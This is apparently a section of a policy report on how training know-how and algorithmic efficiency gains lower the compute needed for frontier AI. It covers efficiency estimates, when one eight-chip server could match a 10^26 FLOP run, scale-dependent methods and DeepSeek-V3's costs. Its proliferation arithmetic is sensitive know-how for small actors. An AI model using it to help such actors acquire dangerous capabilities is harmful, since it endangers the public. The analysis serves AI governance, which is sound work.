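Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up by doing something and find hard to write down. Training AI takes know-how about which data to mix in what proportions, which warning signs in a large run matter, and which promising ideas have already failed. Some of this is tacit, but much of the rest could be written down, and companies keep it secret.

Reflection's account shows what the work involves. Before the main run, the team tested each proposed change on a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million active parameters up to 6 billion. For every change it calculated

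compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need for the same loss ÷ compute the new recipe used

A result of 1.2 means the old recipe would have needed 20% more compute. Differences under 5% could be chance, and results from models with fewer than half a billion parameters were of little use. The team adopted a change only if it helped reliably at several model sizes without making training less stable.

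Small tests can also give misleading results. A small model trains on less text, so it may never repeat any, while the final model will train on some of its data several times. A change that works well with fresh text may do badly with repeated text. Reflection therefore shrank the dataset for each small model, so that every size repeated its data about as often as Beam would.

Other problems appear mainly at large scale. Beam divides most of its layers into 256 groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. If too many tokens go to a few experts, most of the others are wasted, and this imbalance can start late in a training run that had looked healthy. Reflection addressed this by gradually reducing the size of the corrections that balance the load during training. By the end, the busiest expert did only 4% more than an equal share of the work.

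Reflection has now published this remedy, along with its exact learning rate and two less successful alternatives for another part of the model. The next developer can save the time those experiments took. Reflection had itself saved time by taking much of Beam's expert design, and parts of its reinforcement learning, from papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Developers don't always stay this open. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 questions about pretraining. Between successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases and rose in 6. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the paper's standard for disclosing how much of the data came from each subject area. A company can therefore release a model's weights and still withhold much of how it was trained. The scoring covers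 only pretraining, and it is strict, so a partial answer can score zero.

The companies with the strongest models guard their methods more closely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described this as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company has a commercial interest in treating its methods as valuable, but it has little reason to annoy its evaluators over details that rivals couldn't use. If a few passages in a public report could speed up a rival, that part of the know-how isn't tacit, and a departing employee or stolen document could reveal it.

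Anthropic was just as guarded about Mythos Preview. It credited the gains it could identify to human research and gave no details. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model made more than eight months' worth of ordinary progress in two months.

### Companies with plenty of chips that fell behind

Meta is the best-documented case. In 2025 it trained a flagship model called Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, on 32,000 chips and more than 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that is at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about fifteen times Beam's pretraining compute. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially. According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta dropped it before release because it performed poorly.

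Meta lacked neither money nor chips, but *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) described it as falling behind in model performance "despite seemingly unlimited resources". By then Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI at a valuation of about $30 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to run Meta's AI work. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic.

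SpaceX's AI unit is a more recent example. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that Elon Musk told Cursor's staff in August 2026 that the unit had fallen behind its competitors. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the purchase of Cursor as an attempt to catch up.

SpaceX could also have used the chips it rents out for its own research. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites New York Times figures of about $800 million a month from Google and about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once all the capacity Anthropic ordered arrives in December. Together, these payments would pay for nearly 28 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every month. Musk evidently thinks the chips earn more when rented to companies that know better how to use them or have more customers.

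Neither case isolates know-how as the cause, because management, a late start or a poor choice of product could each explain some of the gap. Both companies also built large and capable models. Meta claimed that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier. Meta and SpaceX are behind in the race for customers, but a model too weak to win that race could still be dangerous.

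### How many people there are, and how fast they move

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A rough count suggests the lower end of that range. If the five largest developers each have 500 people working directly on training, and fifteen smaller ones have 150 each, the total is 4,750. Those staff numbers are guesses. Probably only a few hundred of these people have led a very large training run. The number of skilled people will matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

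A few thousand people are enough to spread knowledge quickly, especially since many of them live near one another and change employers often. California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave can't lawfully take documents, but they remember which experiments failed. In 2023 three researchers left Meta and Google DeepMind to found Mistral in Paris, and about five months later the company released its first model, a small one with seven billion parameters.

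Outsiders can also work backwards from a finished product. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published the method. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see this as a repeating cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and others work out what it did and copy it. They found that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before, but they counted only three eras and chose the benchmarks partly by taste. They also think R1 was of little practical use, so copying a method in four months may not mean matching the product.

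Beam is a fair test of what a newcomer can do with published papers and experienced staff. Its final pretraining run and main reinforcement learning run together took about 11 million chip-hours, or about $55 million at the same assumed price, excluding experiments and salaries. Reflection considers Beam competitive with GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open-weight model. But GLM-5.3 was out by August, three months before Beam, so Reflection had caught up only with developers who were themselves behind the leaders.

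### A barrier or a delay

A lack of data and know-how seems mainly to delay a company or state that already has the compute and is trying to follow the leaders rather than overtake them. Mistral took five months to build a small model. Reflection had a large one, Beam, less than three years after its founding, and spent only part of that time on it. How long the delay lasts depends mostly on whom the newcomer can hire. Getting public text adds little to it, and practice tasks add more cost than time for a developer that can generate its own.

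Know-how is more of a barrier for groups that skilled people won't work for. Mistral and Reflection could recruit openly and offer salaries and shares. A terrorist group can't advertise for someone who has managed ten thousand chips, and Barnett thinks that even a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. But a terrorist group is unlikely to have ten thousand chips either, so it would do better to look for a finished model than to train one. Its lack of staff therefore adds little to the protection that the need for compute already gives.

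## How better methods cut the computing power needed

The need for large amounts of compute keeps small groups out for as long as it lasts, but the compute needed for any given task has tended to shrink. For example, training an ImageNet classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware, and the rest came from methods that needed fewer operations.

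Estimates for image models in general allow a rough split. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, uses a figure from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who found that better methods cut the compute needed by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. Over four years that gives

share due to methods ≈ 10^(0.4 × 4) ≈ 40-fold

share due to cheaper hardware ≈ 200 ÷ 40 = 5-fold

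The hardware share is plausible, since Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give a fourfold improvement in four years. But Erdil and Besiroglu's 80% interval for the gain from better methods runs from 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year. At the low end, methods would account for only about a 9-fold fall in cost, and hardware would have had to become more than 20 times cheaper in four years, much faster than chips normally improve. At the high end, methods alone would have cut the cost by more than it actually fell.

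### Measuring the gain

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given performance. To measure a change in it, researchers fix a level of performance and calculate the efficiency gain, which is the compute an older method needs divided by the compute a newer one needs. Reflection used this ratio to judge single changes to Beam's recipe. Applied to the whole field over several years, it leads to a second quantity, effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some chosen date. If methods are nine times as efficient as they were in 2024, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ in 2024 terms. It should produce a model about as good as a run nine times the size would have produced then. For someone with a fixed budget,

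effective compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain

Chip prices affect only the middle term.

The result depends on the level of performance researchers choose as the target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the boom in deep learning. The requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. That is about 1.7-fold a year, well below Erdil and Besiroglu's 2.5-fold for the same field. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains how the choice of target can cause such differences. An early model can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so later methods don't look much better. It might never reach a hard target, however much compute it used, so better methods then seem to explain nearly all the progress.

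### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

For language models, the usual starting point is about 3-fold a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining. A standard scaling law predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. To allow for better methods, the analysis treated each later model as if it had more parameters and more text than it had, and worked out how fast these additions must have grown to fit the published losses.

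*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures from 2025: a guess of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3-fold from Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's group started from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, included only open models to reduce the effect of price wars, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They measured the cost of running models rather than training them, so their estimate supports the training figure less than it seems to.

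Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6-fold by using test results in place of loss. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models master them, so no single one covers a long period. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Because many models have scores on several of the benchmarks, the fit can put an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses a rescaled version of this scale.

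They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(FLOP) + b

In this formula k measures how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama family, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by

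e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

Total capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year on this scale, so better methods account for a little over half of the progress and bigger training runs for the rest.

The estimate of 6-fold a year is uncertain because k comes from just three families of four models each. The first Llama generation gives 5-fold a year, the second gives 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Llama 3.1 gives the highest estimate because its k is unusually low. A low k means that extra compute helps little, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 family least but had no strong reason to leave it out.

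The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. Scher drew a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute at each date, and found that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This measures progress in matching a capability that an earlier model has already reached, which is the right measure for the spread of dangerous capabilities because a follower only needs to match an older frontier model.

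One objection is that the top of this range depends on a few early models that used far more compute than they needed, such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which did at least as well on most benchmarks after about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a ninth as much. At a constant rate, that would be an improvement of more than 300-fold a year, a rate nobody thinks methods reach. The gap was so large because Meta had trained a large model with a plain design, and DeepSeek's design was much more efficient. Still, at several capability levels in Scher's data that don't involve the inefficient models, the compute needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year. The objection therefore weakens the estimate of 60-fold a year much more than the estimate of 16-fold.

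Other problems affect the whole range. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so a recent small model may match an older large one on benchmarks but be less useful in practice. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which saves training compute but uses more compute for every question. Distillation can also make a follower's training compute look low, because the figure leaves out the compute someone else used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

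Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates can change a result by close to a factor of ten. It also says that much of the gain may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Anyone with a good dataset can benefit from it without knowing how it was made, and Nvidia already gives away large, well-filtered ones. Gains from better data could therefore reach newcomers faster than gains that take an experienced team to copy, unless developers keep the data secret.

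This evidence supports a cautious estimate of 3-fold for pretraining alone and a reasonable central estimate of 6-fold for general ability. A rate of 16-fold or more may hold for a year or two after a new capability appears, while other developers find less wasteful ways to match the first model that had it. There is much less reason to expect that rate to last for many years at the same level of capability.

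### One server for a year

Small differences in the annual rate add up to long differences in time. A common type of AI server holds eight H100 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for a large run, then in a year the server delivers

8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²³ FLOP

At $2 per chip-hour, a year's rent is about $140,000, which a small company or a well-off individual could pay. The server falls short of a 10²⁶ FLOP run by a factor of 1,000. If the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold each year, the wait is

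years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r)

| Fall per year | Basis | Years until one server is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), pretraining | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.7 |

The calculation's main assumption is that methods improve as fast for small runs as for large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design that makes a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient might make a 10²⁰ FLOP run only 10% more efficient. Ho and colleagues also assumed the same rate at every scale, because they didn't have the data to test it. If many of the improvements work only in large runs, the times in the table are too short.

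The starting figure matters less than one might expect. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while a dangerous future capability might take ten times as much. If the computing power needed falls 3-fold a year, a tenfold error in the starting figure adds or removes 2.1 years. The difference is 1.3 years at 6-fold a year and about seven months at 60-fold.

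The server's owner also needs to know the training recipe and get it right without the experiments and failed runs that a developer pays for. Memory is less of an obstacle. By the rule of six, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which comes to about 460 gigabytes for this model, and eight H100s have 640. Estimates of past progress can't show whether a model that small could ever do what a 10²⁶ FLOP model does.

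Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, $140,000 would be enough after 4.8 years with methods improving 3-fold a year, or 3.2 years with methods improving 6-fold a year. But rental prices don't follow a smooth trend, and they rose 30% in early 2026. Small buyers gain little from better hardware while large buyers are bidding for all of it, so most of the reduction would have to come from better methods.

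Magic, a small American startup that wants to automate coding and AI research, has already trained a model at close to this scale. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a run of 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the eight-chip server about 19 months and cost Magic about half a million dollars on newer chips. On private code kept out of Magic's training data, the model matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro before post-training, which had taken 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic estimates its computing advantage at roughly 50-fold, based on a curve fitted to several runs.

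That multiplier depends on the test. Against the same DeepSeek model, Magic reports 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems, 45-fold on recent research papers in general and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Magic chose its training data to favour code and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, while DeepSeek's model is built for general use. Part of the saving comes from leaving subjects out. That may be fine for somebody who wants one dangerous skill, but a broadly capable model wouldn't get that part of the saving.

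The two models also differed in ability despite their equal loss. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A larger Magic model, trained with 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP for about $4 million, reached 72%. The comparison is unfair to the smaller model because DeepSeek had probably spent far more on reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed some of the gap. Even so, in September 2026, training with 10²³ FLOP produced a model that was good at predicting code but fairly weak at mathematics, and Magic had needed nearly two years of research to achieve that.

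### The loss curves of 2026

The estimates in the table use models from 2025 or earlier. Evidence from 2026 comes mainly from the leading developers. Pachocki, for example, published a record of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, has a loss of 0.761, and 机器之心 reports 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

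Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures use the natural logarithm instead of bits, so perplexity is e to the power of the loss. Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These seemingly small gains accompanied large changes in ability. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with a transformation in mathematics and cybersecurity, and thinks another jump may come at 0.68 to 0.70.

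Most of the fall is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluator METR, date the turning point to February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that the plausible range for this speed-up is 4- to 10-fold, and that the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much.

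Does this mean that methods are improving seven times as fast? The chart can't settle it, because OpenAI didn't publish how much compute each model took. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP along the bottom. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law, a fall from 0.90 to 0.761 corresponds to

(0.90 ÷ 0.761)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 30 times as much effective compute

That exponent came from much older models and different text, so the 30 is only an illustration. If OpenAI used ten times as much actual compute for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-5.2, its methods would have become three times as efficient, and if it used three times as much, they would have become ten times as efficient. The difference matters a lot to a group with one server, which might copy a better method but can't copy a larger data centre.

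In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a general acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it completed a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research yielding results all at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining and, in several larger runs over five or six months, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used chips it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

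Anthropic's loss record gives the idea some support. Its loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November its best internal model had reached 0.225, so the rate since April has been about 0.043 a year. That is roughly double the earlier rate, whereas OpenAI's rate rose sevenfold. Part of the doubling may come from comparing a model on its release date with one that Anthropic has not released. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. If methods across the whole field had suddenly started improving seven times as fast, Anthropic's rate would probably have risen more than it did.

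Measurement error could also explain some of the contrast in OpenAI's record. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. GPT-4o uses a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, with longer tokens, so the same passage contains fewer tokens and each is harder to predict. This raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the passage equally well. Without a correction, the change would hide progress between the two models and make the slow years look slower than they were. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

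Another concern is that OpenAI tested on code, and newer models train on more of it. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models and found that their losses on code, web pages and other material were closely correlated, so code is an acceptable measure, at least for open models.

OpenAI's jump most likely combines delayed research, larger runs and some real acceleration, in proportions that nobody outside the company can work out. The acceleration could grow. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and that its coding system has contributed insights to pretraining. If AI does more of the research, a rate measured from 2012 to 2023 may be a poor guide to 2027.

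### Gains that loss leaves out

Loss also doesn't reflect most of what reinforcement learning adds, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 showed. Kaplan counts this among the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to a wider gap, between GPT-4o and o3. Their losses are almost the same, at 0.902 for o3, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, 22 points more than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. They all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

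OpenAI's models therefore rapidly became more capable during its flat years. An estimate based on pretraining loss, like the 3-fold one, misses such progress entirely. For Ivanov's open models, such progress came to 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

These gains take extra compute, so not all of them count as efficiency. Reinforcement learning needs compute of its own, and developers have been using more for it. Models like o3 also owe part of their scores to long reasoning, which shifts some of the computation from training to running the model. This would limit someone with an eight-chip server more than a company with a data centre, but that person could still run the whole server on one problem for weeks.

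## Which improvements work on small budgets, and who finds them

The waits calculated for the eight-chip server assume that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. Some do, but others pay off only in large runs, because their efficiency gain grows with the size of the run. Suppose an old and a new training method each follow a scaling law like the one from 2020, with exponents α_old and α_new. When the new method replaces an old run of C FLOP,

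efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − α_old ÷ α_new)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the improvement is scale-independent, meaning the gain is the same in a small run as in a large one. If the new method has the higher exponent, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the gain grows with the size of the run. With hypothetical exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grows 4.6-fold for every 10,000-fold increase in C. A method that looks no better than the old one in a student's test could therefore save a large developer most of its computing bill.

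### Five methods on two small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the distinction with nanoGPT, a short public program for training models like OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They trained two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each on web text. Then they changed the method and counted the steps the new version needed to reach the loss that the plain version had at the end:

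gain = 50,000 ÷ steps the changed version needed

They expected three of the methods to help at any scale. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range. Rotary position embeddings encode how far apart two tokens are. FlashAttention does the same calculation but moves less data around the chip. The other two methods change attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention stores less data about each earlier token.

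| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three methods together made the smaller model about 3.5 times as efficient. Sparse attention had a gain below 1, meaning that it roughly doubled the compute the smaller model needed. In the larger model, the two attention methods needed almost no extra compute, as one would expect if they help only at larger scales.

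The labels fit less well than this suggests. The combined gain from the three "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to show whether it would keep falling. The runs were also short compared with a full nanoGPT run, which takes about 600,000 steps. The figures for sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model, it reached a lower loss than the plain version (3.418 compared with 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already worth using at 110 million parameters.

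Counting operations misses some savings. FlashAttention did not reduce the number of operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. That would save someone who rents chips by the hour a third of the bill.

The largest gains in the published record come from methods that Sanderson and colleagues class as scale-dependent. They credit the transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, with a 20- to 50-fold gain. They credit none of the scale-independent methods they reviewed with even a 2-fold gain in operations. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, suggests in the newsletter *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

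### How much of the past decade's progress needed scale

The estimate of 3-fold a year for pretraining compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild that total from individual inventions. When they removed the inventions from a small model, they could account for less than 10-fold. Including published estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, raised the amount they could account for to less than 100-fold.

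They then tested whether scale explained the rest. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated that an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM.

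A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. The 2020 scaling law had led developers to build models that were too large and train them on too little text. Fixing the balance in 2022 was worth 3.7-fold at 2023 scale and very little in small runs. The scale-independent inventions add 2.6-fold, which gives

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400-fold

The first two factors make up 88% of this total, measured in orders of magnitude. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the decade's progress might come to only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better methods than small developers have.

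The figure of 352 is extrapolated from tiny models across several orders of magnitude. Few people have worked out how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might shrink the gap. The reconstruction also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

But 10¹⁶ FLOP is far too small a budget to matter for the spread of dangerous AI. A good gaming laptop could perform that much computation in about 17 minutes. The eight-chip server, which delivers 10²³ FLOP in a year, would pass 1.3 × 10²² in 47 days. If the extrapolation is right, the server's owner already has nearly all of the 3,400-fold gain, because a run that counted as large in 2023 is now within reach of a small company. The owner would miss out only on methods that start to help above 10²³ FLOP, which the experiments could not test for. Magic's run of 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP is some evidence that many recent methods work at that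 size.

The study gives a reason to doubt that the yearly rates will hold for a fixed budget. Developers of notable models increased their compute about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they did. Measured against the LSTM, this looked like continuing progress even in years when nobody invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers would seem to gain about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with a standard transformer. A group that stays at 10²³ FLOP doesn't get this gain from scale, so 3-fold a year may be too fast for it, and the six-year wait that this rate implies may be too short.

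### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it became the best-known case of a strong model from restricted hardware. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the chip-hours:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours |
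|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Sanderson and colleagues compare those hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model no stronger than V3. Meta used eleven times as many hours, and on a better chip, the H100.

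DeepSeek's figures, which some people doubted, are consistent with the size of the model. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which over the reported chip-hours works out to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, an ordinary rate for a well-run cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) instead started from standard scaling formulas and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. It concludes that DeepSeek found a design that needs fewer operations per token, and that the scaling laws still held.

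The published cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run. The technical report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster, whose 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. The figure is therefore what one successful run costs an organisation that already has the method, the staff and access to a cluster. DeepSeek then published much of its method, so the next developer's total cost could be closer to $5.6 million than DeepSeek's own was.

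Sanderson and colleagues point to methods that would work for a group with one server, including mixed-precision training and latent attention. Mixed-precision training does much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and anyone with an H100 can use it. Latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly reduces the computing resources needed to process long texts once the model is running. It also works on a small machine.

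The third is mixture of experts, which Beam also uses. It reduces the number of operations but not the memory needed. At 16 bytes per parameter, training all 671 billion of V3's parameters takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory, as much as 134 H100s have. DeepSeek reduces this by using 8-bit numbers, but not nearly enough to fit the training on one server. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts gives a 7- to 11-fold gain, mainly in runs above 10²³ FLOP.

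However, their own evidence includes a success at a smaller scale. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters matched Meta's LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the compute. Meta trained LLaMA 2 7B on two trillion tokens, so 40% of its compute is about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, or four months on the eight-chip server. The 16 billion parameters also fit in the server's memory. At this scale, the method gives a 2.5-fold gain, so a small group would get part of the benefit of DeepSeek's most important method, which is more than the word "scale-dependent" implies.

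V3 is more useful as evidence of what companies and states can do under export controls. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. The company got close to the frontier with 2,048 slightly inferior chips, but that is still enough to fill 256 of those servers.

### The compute it takes to find an improvement

Using a published method is much easier than finding one. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the original paper.

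Many of the improvements took very little computing power to develop. The experiments reported in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now repeat them all in about 28 hours. FlashAttention took about 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or eighteen days on one H100. Nine of the 36 improvements used a negligible number of operations because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. ZeRO, which spreads one model's training over many chips, needed hardware about as powerful as fifty H100s.

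Barnett then found that a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers with less compute would have planned their experiments more carefully or let them run for longer. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically. He also expects export controls to have little effect on the rate of discovery, because rival states already have enough chips for the experiments.

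His totals leave out a lot of compute, though. Papers report the experiments that worked, and each innovation builds on earlier research that took compute of its own. The totals also omit most of the later work that showed an idea still held up in large models, and all the methods that closed developers keep to themselves. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the compute required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten years' work for the eight-chip server.

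Testing at scale is the expensive part, but smaller tests can mislead. In its 2020 scaling law, the group at OpenAI got the balance between model size and amount of training text wrong, partly because its models were small. DeepMind corrected the error two years later with larger experiments. Reflection also learned little from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

Tom Davidson, who writes about how AI could speed up its own development, doubts that the need for large-scale experiments holds researchers back much. He argues that they can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can run the largest ones. Josephson accepts this but replies that a leading developer's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains, but far more than independent researchers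 have.

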